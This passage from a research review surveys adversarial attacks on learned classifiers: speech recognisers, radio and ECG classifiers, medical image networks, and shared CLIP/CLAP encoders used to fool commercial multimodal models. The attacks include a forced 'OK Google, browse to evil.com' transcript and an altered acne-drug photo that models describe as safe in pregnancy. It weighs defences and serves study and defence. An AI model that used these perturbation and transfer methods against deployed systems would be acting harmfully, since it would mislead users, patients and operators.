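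Larger versions were less vulnerable. The same attack raised the word error rate to 96% for the smallest multilingual model and 34% for the largest. Even the largest did slightly worse under the attack than under white noise a hundred times stronger, which gave it an error rate of 33%.

In a targeted attack, Olivier and Raj altered 17 recordings to make models transcribe them as "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The attack succeeded on 9 to 17 of the recordings, depending on the model, though the larger multilingual models required louder perturbations. The first word was especially hard to change, so the researchers gave it double weight in the loss.

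Some of Whisper's individual decisions also affect everything after them. If the language isn't specified, a multilingual version first identifies it with an ordinary classification step. Thirty steps of PGD, at about 0.6% of the speech's amplitude, were enough to make it misidentify the language. The word error rate then passed 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which were rare in the training data. Adding the same perturbation to any recording raised the rate by 20 to 40 percentage points in all the languages tested.

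Another such decision is when to stop. Whisper produces text piece by piece until it generates a marker that ends the transcript. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) describes earlier work by Raina and colleagues, who trained a single short audio snippet that makes Whisper produce this marker too soon. As with silence in the 2018 attack, the attacker does not have to control a whole sentence.

### One frequency out of 240,000

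Programs that sort music or recognise emotions give one label per recording, so they lack the protection that comes from outputting a sequence. In *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*, Kelly and Chockler (2026) tested eight public models, five for music genres and three for emotions in singing. They used no gradients, only observations of how the outputs changed.

Kelly and Chockler's program splits a recording into about 240,000 frequencies and removes groups of them to see which ones the label depends on. It ranks the frequencies by importance, then alters the top one. If the label stays the same, it alters the top two, and so on. Changing one frequency changed the label 58% of the time, and changing five did so 78% of the time. A version that alters frequencies only in short stretches of the recording changed the label 62% of the time, with changes that they describe as inaudible.

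A frequency here is a steady tone that lasts for the whole clip, so even a slight alteration changes almost every value in the waveform, whereas altering one pixel changes only one point in an image. The search also picked the most influential frequency, and one chosen at random would presumably do far less. Genres overlap too, so a small change is enough to switch the label of a clip that is nearly as much rock as metal. The reverse test is harder to dismiss. When the researchers combined several of the minimal sets of frequencies for one genre, the models still recognised the genre, although the result did not sound like music.

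### Compression, filters and checks over time

Small perturbations are fragile, so an obvious defence is to process every recording before transcribing it, but attackers can adapt. Even slight random noise cancelled Carlini and Wagner's original attacks while leaving ordinary speech recognisable. They then built attacks that survived added noise by optimising over many random samples of it, which made the perturbation about 10 dB louder. MP3 compression has no useful gradient, so they computed gradients as if compression changed nothing, and the errors averaged out over many steps. The resulting attack survived compression, but its perturbation was about 15 dB louder, or 5.6 times the amplitude, which made it easier to hear. Nafez and colleagues report that preprocessing also often fails against transferred attacks and can harm ordinary transcription.

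Adding stronger noise gives more protection against attacks but causes more errors on clean speech. Olivier and Raj tested this on a small Whisper model, using an attack with one hundredth of the speech's amplitude. The word error rate under attack fell from 80% to 21%, but on clean speech it rose from 3.4% to 9.6%.

Another defence uses the order of words in speech. The program transcribes the first part of a recording on its own and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. Ordinary speech should give nearly the same words both times, but an attack optimised for the whole recording may fail on the first part alone. The 2021 review lists this check as effective only against attackers who don't know about it. An attacker who knows about it can include shortened recordings in the search, as Qin and colleagues included simulated rooms.

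The review lists only one defence as effective against adaptive attackers. It tests whether a sound came from a human or a loudspeaker, without examining the words, and it works from up to 5 metres away. It can't protect a service that transcribes uploaded files or phone calls, because there is no loudspeaker in the room to detect.

Nafez and colleagues trained private fine-tuned models on attacks built against the public version, to teach them to resist the attacks an outsider could make. An attacker who knew the method could use it to train a similar model on their own data and build attacks that still transferred to the private model. The researchers then added attacks that used the gradients of both the public and the private model. This improved resistance to the adaptive attacker but weakened protection against the simpler one. Their complete method lowered the word error rate under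 the simpler attack from 92.6% to 27.8%, still well above the 16.4% that undefended models achieved on clean speech.

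## Radio signals and heart recordings

People can't perceive radio signals, and reading a heart recording takes training, so the condition that people still perceive the original category needs a substitute. Researchers ask instead whether the intended receiver can still decode the radio message, or whether a clinician would still give the same diagnosis from the heart recording.

### A radio signal as pairs of numbers

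A transmitter sends data by varying the strength, phase or frequency of a radio wave according to a scheme called its modulation. A receiver compares the incoming wave with two reference waves a quarter of a cycle apart and records two numbers at each instant, I (in-phase) and Q (quadrature). If the pair is plotted as a point, its distance from the origin gives the wave's strength and its angle gives the phase. BPSK, a simple scheme, switches between two opposite points, while QAM16 uses a grid of sixteen. A modulation classifier identifies the scheme from a short series of these pairs, which an eavesdropper has to do before decoding an unfamiliar signal.

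Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, attacked a public network that takes 128 pairs of numbers as input and classifies the signal as one of 11 modulations. For each possible wrong answer, their white-box attack follows the gradient to find the shortest step that causes an error, then keeps the shortest of these steps. They measured steps by the L2 norm because its square is proportional to the power an attacker has to transmit.

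Every receiver also picks up random noise, so they judged a perturbation against that:

perturbation power / noise power = (perturbation power / signal power) × (signal power / noise power).

In decibels (10 times the base-10 logarithm of a power ratio), the two factors on the right add. Sadeghi and Larsson call a perturbation quasi-imperceptible if it is no stronger than the noise. When the perturbation was about as strong as the noise, their attack caused an error every time at all three signal-to-noise ratios they plotted.

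Ordinary jamming is much less effective at the same power. Suppose the signal has ten times the power of the noise, a ratio of 10 dB. A jammer that transmits random noise at the existing noise level only doubles the noise, which lowers the ratio to 7 dB.

To use the white-box attack, an attacker must know the signal in advance. To avoid this, Sadeghi and Larsson computed the gradients for a sample of signals and used the main direction the gradients shared as a universal perturbation. With a tenth of the signal's power, it halved the network's accuracy, doing far more damage than random noise of equal power. A perturbation computed on a surrogate network with a different design worked about as well. *Black-box Adversarial ML Attack on Modulation Classification* (2019) also reports transfer, with a 60% drop in performance for two types of network.

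### A prediction of 24 decibels

By the linear explanation, the advantage over jamming should grow with the square root of the number of inputs. For 256 inputs, that gives

√256 = 16, and 20 · log₁₀ 16 ≈ 24 dB.

A jammer would need 16 times the amplitude, or 256 times the power, to move the score as far.

Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, measured the advantage on the same collection of signals with a similar network. An FGSM perturbation with a tenth of the signal's power reduced accuracy to below that of random guessing. Random noise needed about six times as much power (8 dB more) to reduce accuracy by the same amount. The measured advantage is 16 dB smaller than the prediction.

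Part of the gap comes from FGSM, which suits an L∞ budget but wastes some power when the budget limits power instead. If the gradient's components are normally distributed, the loss is about 2 dB.

Most of the rest probably comes from comparing the attacks at such high power. The perturbation's amplitude was almost a third of the signal's, and a gradient computed at the original signal is unreliable that far away. In one QAM16 example, the network failed once the perturbation reached about a thousandth of the signal's power. When Flowers and colleagues made the perturbation much stronger, the correct answer's score rose again until it almost matched the leading wrong answer's.

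The square-root rule covers only how far noise moves a score. Noise with nearly two-thirds of the signal's power also blurs the points, which makes schemes with closely spaced points hard for any classifier to tell apart. Flowers and colleagues didn't measure the two effects separately, so how much each contributes is uncertain.

Another of their experiments does support the idea that networks with more inputs are easier to attack. They trained three copies of a network, one to read 128 pairs, one 256 and one 512. Without an attack, the copy with the longest input was the most accurate. Once the perturbation exceeded about 3% of the signal's power, the order reversed and the copy with the shortest input did best. Tanay and Griffin saw no such effect when they enlarged images of digits, so input size alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a network is.

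### Sending the attack through the air

In all these tests, the researchers added the perturbation directly to the classifier's input. As Flowers and colleagues point out, this assumes that the attacker has already broken into the receiver. A transmitted perturbation arrives weaker and later, with its phase rotated. If the phase is rotated by an angle φ relative to the signal, the perturbation's effect on a linear score is multiplied by cos φ. At 60° half the effect remains, at 90° none remains, and at 180° the perturbation helps the classifier. Reflections add delayed copies, and a slight mismatch between the frequencies of the transmitter and receiver makes the angle drift during the recording.

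Noise at the receiver can undo an attack too. In one BPSK example, noise with half the perturbation's power was enough to make the network correct again on average. In an example with QPSK, which uses four points, noise made the output less stable but did not correct it. Two examples with other modulations showed neither effect.

The attacker may also be the transmitter, trying to hide its modulation from an eavesdropper. This solves the timing problem because the signal and the perturbation travel together, but the perturbation can also cause errors for the intended receiver. For BPSK with a signal more than 15 dB above the noise, Flowers and colleagues lowered the eavesdropper's accuracy to about zero without noticeably increasing bit errors. At 10 dB, the transmitter had to raise its power by about 2 dB to keep the error rate unchanged. QPSK needed an increase of about 4 dB, with the eavesdropper's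 accuracy below 20%. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) develops this use further, treating the perturbation as protection for the signal.

An attacker with a separate transmitter does not know how its perturbation will line up in time with the signal. Sadeghi and Larsson shifted their universal perturbation by random amounts and found it nearly as destructive, but they did not model the radio channel. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020) simulated the channel and found networks vulnerable to both targeted and untargeted attacks.

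Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, used purification to defend a modulation classifier. They trained a network to recover clean signals from noisy ones and put it in front of the classifier. Compared with adversarial training, this raised robust accuracy under PGD by at least 20.58% and clean accuracy by 10.20%, both relative gains measured at a single noise level. The strength of the cleaning has to be a compromise, since weak cleaning leaves too much of the perturbation and strong cleaning damages the signal.

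### Recognising a device by its flaws

Two radios of the same model transmit slightly differently because their components are never identical. A neural network can learn these differences, known as a radio fingerprint, and use them to check which device is transmitting. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained such networks on ten transmitters that use LoRa, a low-power radio standard for sensors and similar devices. The receiver stood two metres away in an office.

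A white-box PGD perturbation with a thousandth of the signal's power lowered one network's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%. Random noise of the same power had hardly any effect. Impersonating a chosen device took more power. The network classified 71.6% of packets as coming from that device when the perturbation had 0.3% of the signal's power, and 98.9% when it had about a third of the signal's power.

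Ma and colleagues then assumed an attacker who has only their own devices and a surrogate of a different design. This attacker can start only after detecting a packet from its opening signals, and then faces further delays of up to a millisecond. A universal perturbation with 1.6% of the signal's power still caused errors in 81.7% of packets, compared with about 0.4% for random noise. Such an attack can cause errors in at most about 90% of packets, because a strong universal perturbation makes the network attribute every packet to the same device, and that device sent a tenth of them.

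These figures suggest a larger advantage over jamming than the 8 dB for modulation. Noise 12 dB stronger than the PGD perturbation caused almost no errors, although that test used a second group of devices. A larger advantage would fit the idea that the square-root rule works better at low power. But the input here is a spectrogram, a picture of frequencies over time, so the 24 dB figure doesn't apply.

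Timing mattered more than in Sadeghi and Larsson's work. A perturbation aligned with the packet did better than an unaligned one, even though it missed the beginning of the packet. Timing probably mattered more here because the fingerprint system always lines up the start of the packet before classifying it, whereas a modulation classifier must handle signals that begin at any point.

Ma and colleagues recorded real packets but added the perturbations digitally, after preprocessing. A transmitted attack would also have to survive the radio channel and the preprocessing, so 81.7% is probably too high for an attack over the air.

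### Electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage over time. Some smartwatches record ECGs and check them for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), published in *Nature Medicine* in 2020, Han, Hu and colleagues attacked a network that had won a public contest to detect atrial fibrillation. The contest data contained 8,528 recordings, each 9 to 60 seconds long. The network sorted them into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise, with 88% accuracy on the first three classes.

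Ordinary PGD moves neighbouring values up or down in abrupt steps, which leaves square waves that no heart produces. Han and colleagues therefore optimised a perturbation θ that reaches the recording only after smoothing:

x_adv = x + (1/5) · Σ θ ∗ Kᵢ,

where K₁ to K₅ are bell-shaped windows 5 to 19 time steps wide, and θ ∗ Kᵢ replaces each value of θ with a weighted average of its neighbours. Because PGD adjusts θ itself, the search allows for the smoothing from the start. The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly.

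Two clinicians then compared 250 altered recordings with the originals. On average, they judged 246.5 of the pairs to be in the same class. In a separate test, when asked to tell altered recordings from originals, they identified 95% of those made with ordinary PGD but only 62% of the smoothed ones, where guessing would give 50%. These percentages are rough because there were only two reviewers, but the difference is large.

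Han and colleagues found that the altered recordings weren't isolated accidents. They added random noise to one of them, smoothed the result and repeated this 1,000 times, and the network misclassified every version. It also misclassified recordings made by joining the first half of one version to the second half of another.

Clinicians may be harder to fool because they rely on coarser features, such as the time between heartbeats. *ECGadv* (2019) offers the same explanation for a test in which three cardiologists gave altered recordings the same labels as the originals. Most of the changes fell in the valleys of the trace, but the cardiologists measured from peak to peak and attributed the small irregularities to the instrument.

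Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) reports that Han's group considered the attack hard to repeat on data from a real device. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) came closer to real conditions, using off-the-shelf hardware to make a simple diagnosis system misclassify ECG signals. Its method combines a sensor attack with a classifier attack.

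In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) later looked for one perturbation that works on every patient. They allowed only slow, smooth changes of up to 0.1 or 0.2 millivolts, depending on the electrode. The perturbation fooled the network it was built on 82% of the time, and two other networks 58% and 31% of the time. On two other collections of ECGs, it succeeded 29% and 35% of the time. When it worked, the network classified the ECG as a heart attack in 90% of cases.

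These may not be adversarial examples, because the change is visible and imitates a raised segment of the trace that doctors recognise as a sign of a heart attack. If a cardiologist would make the same diagnosis, the network has classified a forged recording correctly. Jia and Liao say cardiologists found the changes medically plausible, but give no figures for how often the cardiologists changed their diagnosis.

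*ConformalShift* (2026) targets a monitor that adjusts its alarm threshold as doctors confirm or correct earlier diagnoses. The threshold depends on the order in which the cases arrive, so an attacker who can delay or advance some of them can change the monitor's decisions without altering the recordings or the classifier. This dependence on order is in the software around the classifier, so training a more robust classifier would not remove it.

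### Medical images and the motive for fraud

The clearest figures come from medical images. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) trained three networks, one each to detect diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma. Each network chose between two answers, so any error produces the answer the attacker wants. The table shows each network's accuracy.

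| Input | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, transferred | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, transferred | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The surrogates had the same design as their targets, which makes attacks more likely to transfer. Finlayson and colleagues consider this realistic because most medical image classifiers are fine-tuned versions of a few public networks. Medical images are also taken in standard positions and lighting, so an attacker avoids many of the problems of attacking a road sign.

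Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, asked who would have a reason to attack a medical classifier. American doctors and insurers already fight over billing codes, and some doctors routinely bill for more expensive services than they provided. If an insurer required a classifier to confirm melanoma before paying for surgery, a dishonest clinic could alter its photographs. A drug company could alter the scans taken after treatment to make a trial succeed. A doctor could also have a less selfish motive, and word a patient's record so that an algorithm approves a painkiller the patient needs.

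A fraudster could also submit another patient's image, but retinas and X-rays are distinctive enough for an insurer to notice the swap. An adversarial perturbation keeps those personal features. Fraud is also hard to prove in borderline cases, where specialists disagree about the diagnosis. By March 2019, however, nobody had found such an attack in health care, so the case for the threat was based on incentives and laboratory results.

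Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues suggest storing a hash, a short code computed from the data, when the device captures an image. If someone alters the file later, its hash will no longer match the stored one. The hash can't reveal a patch stuck to the camera lens, because the image was already altered when the camera recorded it.

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objected that many of these "attacks" resemble the workarounds people use to correct a system's mistakes. On that view, a rule that stops dishonest clinics may also stop doctors whose patients need the painkiller.

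## One public encoder reused in many systems

The medical image classifiers were easy to attack partly because developers had fine-tuned them from a few public networks. Many programs that connect pictures or sounds with language share even more, because they contain the same encoder, the part that turns an image or sound into a list of numbers for the rest of the program to use. Someone who wants to fool such a program can download the encoder and attack that instead.

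### A common space for pictures, sounds and words

The best-known public encoder is CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. It pairs an image encoder with a text encoder, and both produce lists of numbers of the same length, so a program can compare a picture with a sentence directly. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

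CLIP learned from captioned images on the web. Training takes a batch of image-caption pairs, computes the similarity sᵢⱼ between every image i and every caption j, and lowers

−ln( exp(τ·sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(τ·sᵢⱼ) ),

where τ is a scaling factor. A second loss does the same for each caption. Together they move every image towards its own caption and away from the others, without anyone having to define a list of categories.

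To classify a photograph, the user writes one sentence per category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one closest to the photograph. Suppose τ is 100 and the photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to the dog sentence and 0.25 to the cat sentence. The same formula gives "dog" a probability of 99.3%. If an attacker changes the similarities to 0.26 for dog and 0.29 for cat, "cat" gets 95%. Even correct matches have similarities well below 1 because images and texts occupy separate regions of the common space. *GapAttack* (2026) calls this separation the modality gap.

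CLAP does the same for recordings and their descriptions. Microsoft and LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets and models, have each released versions.

### How the encoders spread

A typical model that answers questions about images has an image encoder, a language model and a small network that connects them. According to *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* (2026), developers often freeze the encoder and train only the other two parts, so the encoder keeps whatever weaknesses it had. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) lists LLaVA-1.5 and 1.6, OpenFlamingo and one version of BLIP-2 as containing the same OpenAI CLIP encoder. InstructBLIP and another version of BLIP-2 contain EVA-CLIP, a closely related encoder.

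An attacker with several public encoders f₁, f₂, … can solve

maximise Σₘ cos( fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(t) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where t is a picture of whatever the model should report instead of x. The formula contains nothing about the target's task. In *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*, researchers took images altered to fool classification and gave them to captioning models without further changes. The captions placed the attacker's object in the scene 30% of the time for ordinary photographs and 41% for infrared ones.

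Most of the evidence concerns images. In the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) characterised 65 works, of which 58 involve images or video and 9 involve sound.

### An attack built on public CLAPs alone

*Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer, November 2026) is a large study of sound. The attacker has four public CLAP encoders, two from Microsoft and two from LAION, and never sends the target anything before the attack. They don't know the target's task, design or training data, and only suspect that it depends on CLAP somewhere.

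Their first method is ordinary PGD, run for 1,000 steps. It pushes the four encoders' outputs away from the original sound and towards a target the attacker chooses. Each value in the waveform can change by at most 0.0025, and the resulting perturbation was about 28 to 32 dB weaker than the recording.

The second method generates a new sound instead of using the original recording, because someone who wants to get a gunshot past a detector may not care which gunshot it is. The researchers fine-tuned a sound generator on one kind of sound. The generator starts from noise and removes it step by step, and at each step they steered the result towards a sound that the CLAPs would match to the attacker's target. They made ten candidates and used two independent recognisers to check whether each was still the original kind of sound. Of the candidates that at least one recogniser scored at 0.9 or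 higher, they kept the one that fooled the CLAPs best.

The two methods did about equally well on the four public encoders. The table shows their results on three systems the attacker had never queried, tested with a collection of everyday sounds in 50 categories. The first figure in each cell is the share of correctly classified sounds that the system misclassified after the attack, and the second is the share of all sounds that received the attacker's chosen label.

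| System | Relation to the attacked encoders | Small perturbation | Generated sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 1 | Contains one of them, frozen | 71.2%, 26.5% | 88.0%, 45.4% |
| Pengi | Fine-tuned from a CLAP-trained encoder | 49.8%, 14.3% | 86.2%, 31.8% |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | Same kind of encoder, no shared parameters | 18.3%, 3.3% | 69.2%, 8.2% |

The gap between generated sounds and small perturbations was widest in a search task, where a user types a description and the program returns the ten closest recordings. The attacker plants a sound meant to appear in the results for an unrelated description. On AF-CLAP, the encoder in Audio Flamingo 2, generated sounds reached the top ten in 52.0% of cases and small perturbations in 6.1%. This is the most favourable targeted result on that encoder. With another collection of recordings, generated sounds succeeded 8.9% of the time and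 small perturbations at most 0.5%.

Torp and colleagues did no systematic listening test. This matters more for generated sounds than for faint perturbations, because if a generated "hammer" sounds like a gunshot to people, a program that labels it a gunshot is correct. The two recognisers are a reasonable check, but they classify only 85% to 90% of ordinary sounds correctly, and a candidate had to pass only one of them.

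Fine-tuning gave little protection. The researchers fine-tuned five copies of a LAION encoder for 20 passes through a set of captioned recordings, and the success rate of targeted attacks fell only slightly. Private fine-tuning of Whisper had also given little protection.

Reducing the generated sounds to 8,000 samples per second and converting them back lowered their targeted success rate on a LAION encoder from 79%–86% to about 74%. They also held up better than small perturbations under strong MP3 compression. The researchers then played the sounds through a small loudspeaker on a noisy street in Hollywood and inside a car, and recorded them with an iPhone. Audio Flamingo 2 assigned the attacker's label to 18% to 19% of the generated sounds, compared with 1.25% to 11.8% for small perturbations. Some of these matches are probably due to chance, because Audio Flamingo 2 mislabels more than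 half of the clean sounds in these collections, and one collection has only ten categories.

Torp and colleagues tested only research systems and "make no claim about any particular production system". They also left out speech recognition and music.

### From public encoders to commercial models

For images, researchers have tested commercial models directly. In the newest dated test, from August 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues attacked five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*). Their surrogates were three versions of CLIP; InternVL3, a small open multimodal model; and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. The attack matches small regions of the two pictures as well as the overall encoder output, and varies brightness and colour during the search.

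The experiment used 1,000 pairs of pictures and limited changes to 16 brightness levels out of 255. The commercial model described both the altered picture and the attacker's target picture, and GPT-4o rated how similar the descriptions were. A score of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as a success.

| Model | Better of two earlier attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
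| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Attacks built with CLIP alone get similar results on slightly older models. In September 2026, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, reported an average success rate of 77.1% on ten commercial models, using only three public CLIP models as surrogates. The rate was 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Claude 4.6, 80.9% for Gemini 3.1 and 85.7% for Grok 4.3. Letting a model reason for longer didn't reliably protect it. On GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high effort, perhaps because the model was reasoning from the same misread picture.

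These percentages depend heavily on the scoring and the budget. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) reported success rates of 93% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying them, but it counted a similarity of 0.3 as a success. Three human judges agreed with the automatic verdict in 94% of cases, which gives the lower threshold some support. A version of the attack that could query the target reached 97%, 85% and 70%. Raising the threshold to 0.5 cut those figures to 69%, 59% and 31%. Keeping the threshold at 0.3 but halving the budget to 8 levels gave 82%, 46% and at most 5%.

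Success rates also depend on other details of the set-up. An older method, M-Attack, fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 9% of cases in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests and 42.5% in Jia and colleagues' tests, even though Jia and colleagues used the stricter threshold.

An attack can succeed without any of these refinements. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (May 2026) used plain PGD on public CLIPs, with a budget of 8 levels, to alter photographs of ten celebrities so that each would pass for each of the other nine. Grok 4.2 named the intended person in 54% of the 90 images, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 49%, Llama 4 Maverick in 36% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%. The four models failed to name the real person 84% to 96% of the time. The researchers left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because they decline to identify people.

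In another case, they altered a picture of Roaccutane, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to match a prenatal supplement. Five of six models described the product as safe in pregnancy every time, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug. The attack needed changes of up to 32 levels, probably because the models could read the name on the box.

Forcing one exact answer is much harder than changing a description. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) describes attempts to make five smaller or older GPT models choose a particular wrong answer to questions with pictures. With the best settings, the attempts succeeded 8.7% of the time on average.

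### The same part, or similar rules

Two systems can fail on the same input because they contain the same component, or because they separately learned similar rules. The results for small perturbations of sound favour the first explanation, because the error rate fell from 71% to 50% to 18% as the target's connection to the attacked encoders weakened. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) reports a similar decline for images, in what it calls a preliminary probe. One attack succeeded 82% of the time on CLIP, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. The last two are outside the CLIP family.

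However, a system that contains the attacked encoder doesn't always fail. EnCLAP and ClapCap, two programs that write captions for sounds, each contain one of the four CLAPs unchanged. Torp and colleagues scored how closely the programs' captions matched the attacker's in meaning. Small perturbations raised EnCLAP's score from 0.22 to 0.61, nearly as high as its normal score against the true captions, but raised ClapCap's only from 0.19 to 0.21. The programs process the encoder's output differently, and ClapCap's processing may remove the perturbation's effect.

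The best evidence for similar rules comes from Audio Flamingo 2, which made errors on 69% of the generated sounds although it shares no parameters with the attacked encoders. But its encoder was trained by the same method as theirs, so the result may not hold for other kinds of sound recogniser. The results also don't show whether the two independent recognisers use similar rules, because the researchers kept only sounds that at least one of them got right.

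The commercial results fit both explanations, since the companies don't disclose their encoders. Nie and colleagues compared how different encoders arrange the same 1,000 images and found strong similarities between CLIP and the encoders of two open models, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5. The similarities were sometimes stronger just before the final layer than in it. LLaVA-1.6 contains a CLIP encoder, so only the InternVL-3.5 result bears on whether encoders trained independently become similar.

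Their attack used the same three surrogates as M-Attack but raised the average success rate from 36% to 77%. It did so by randomly switching off parts of the encoders during the search and penalising perturbations that worked on one encoder but not on the others. This is a further hint that the commercial models did not fail only because they contained one of those exact CLIPs. If they had, avoiding the quirks of each encoder should have helped less.

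Nie and colleagues report that their perturbations contain contours of the target picture, so a model that describes the target may be responding partly to a faint image of it that people overlook.

### Robust encoders and a mix of encoders

If one weak encoder can spread a weakness to many systems, one hardened encoder might spread a remedy. A method called FARE fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder f so that even the worst perturbation hardly moves its output away from the original encoder's output f₀ for the clean image:

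minimise, over f, the average of max ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖₂², where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The new encoder gives roughly the same outputs as the old one on clean images, so a developer can put it into an existing model without retraining the rest. Torp and colleagues cite this work as evidence that robustness can carry over to systems that reuse an encoder, but nobody has shown that a hardened CLAP would stop the attacks Torp and colleagues describe. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares FARE with other hardened encoders, including Sim-CLIP and AdvXL.

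Developers may be able to reuse the parameter changes that harden an encoder. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, hardened robot-control models on some tasks and recorded how the visual encoder's parameters changed. They then added the scaled average change to encoders trained for other tasks. With printed adversarial patches in view, this raised a real robot's success rate from 20.3% to 45.8% without adversarial training on the new tasks.

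The other remedy is to use different encoders together. A program could run CLIP and InternViT side by side and raise an alarm when they disagree. By the figures in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, an attack that wasn't designed to fool InternViT would fool both at most 39% of the time, compared with 82% for CLIP alone. The program would still need a way to determine which encoder is right, as a car does when its camera and LiDAR disagree.

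Attackers can also use a mix of encoders. Jia and colleagues combined CLIP with two other kinds, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used eight encoders. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, attacks built on one open model fooled GPT-4o 13% to 16% of the time, attacks built on two did so 41% of the time, and adding more raised the rate only to 45%. A buyer also can't judge the diversity of encoders by their names. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) reports that success depends on the particular pair of models, and that attacks may transfer well from one model to another but poorly in the opposite direction.

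## Experiments on why learned classifiers are fooled

Networks that share no parameters can fail on the same altered input, so at least some failures must have a cause outside any single network. One possible cause is that the networks all learned the same patterns from the data, which predict the category but which people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by training networks on only those patterns.

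"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any quantity f(x) computed from an input, such as how furry the animal in a photograph looks. With two categories, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. A fragile feature ("non-robust" in the paper) is useful but not robustly useful.

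Suppose a faint pattern raises certain pixels by 0.01 in every photograph of a cat and lowers them by 0.01 in every photograph of a dog. The pattern identifies the animal perfectly, but an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.02 can reverse it. Training does not favor the animal's ears over the pattern, because using either one lowers the loss.

### Training on labels that look wrong

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs in ten categories:

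1. Train an ordinary network on the photographs.
2. Choose a new category for each training image. In one version the choice is random. In the other it is always the next category on the list, so every cat becomes a "deer" and every dog a "frog".
3. Alter the image with 100 steps of PGD so that the network assigns it to the new category. The L2 budget is 0.5, or about two brightness levels per value if the change is spread evenly.
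4. Label the altered image with the new category. A person looking through the collection would see cats labelled as deer.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
6. Test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The researchers repeated this on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts larger photographs of animals into nine groups. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test images.

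| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next category as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would classify 10% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The last row is the most surprising, because everything a person can see in those training images is paired with the wrong label. A network that had learned only the visible shapes would call every test cat a deer. To get 43.7% right, the trained network must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in ordinary photographs.

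Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the fragile features. For each training image, they altered an unrelated photograph until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network gave nearly the same values for both. The altered photograph shares with the training image mainly the features that this network uses. A network given ordinary training on the altered photographs classified 85.4% of clean test images correctly and 48.2% under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original training images gave 4.5% under the same attack. When the researchers used an ordinary network to make the altered photographs, accuracy under attack was 0.8%.

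Changing only the training images can make a network much more robust. This change achieved only part of the robustness that adversarial training achieves directly, which was 82.5% at that budget.

### The replies in *Distill*

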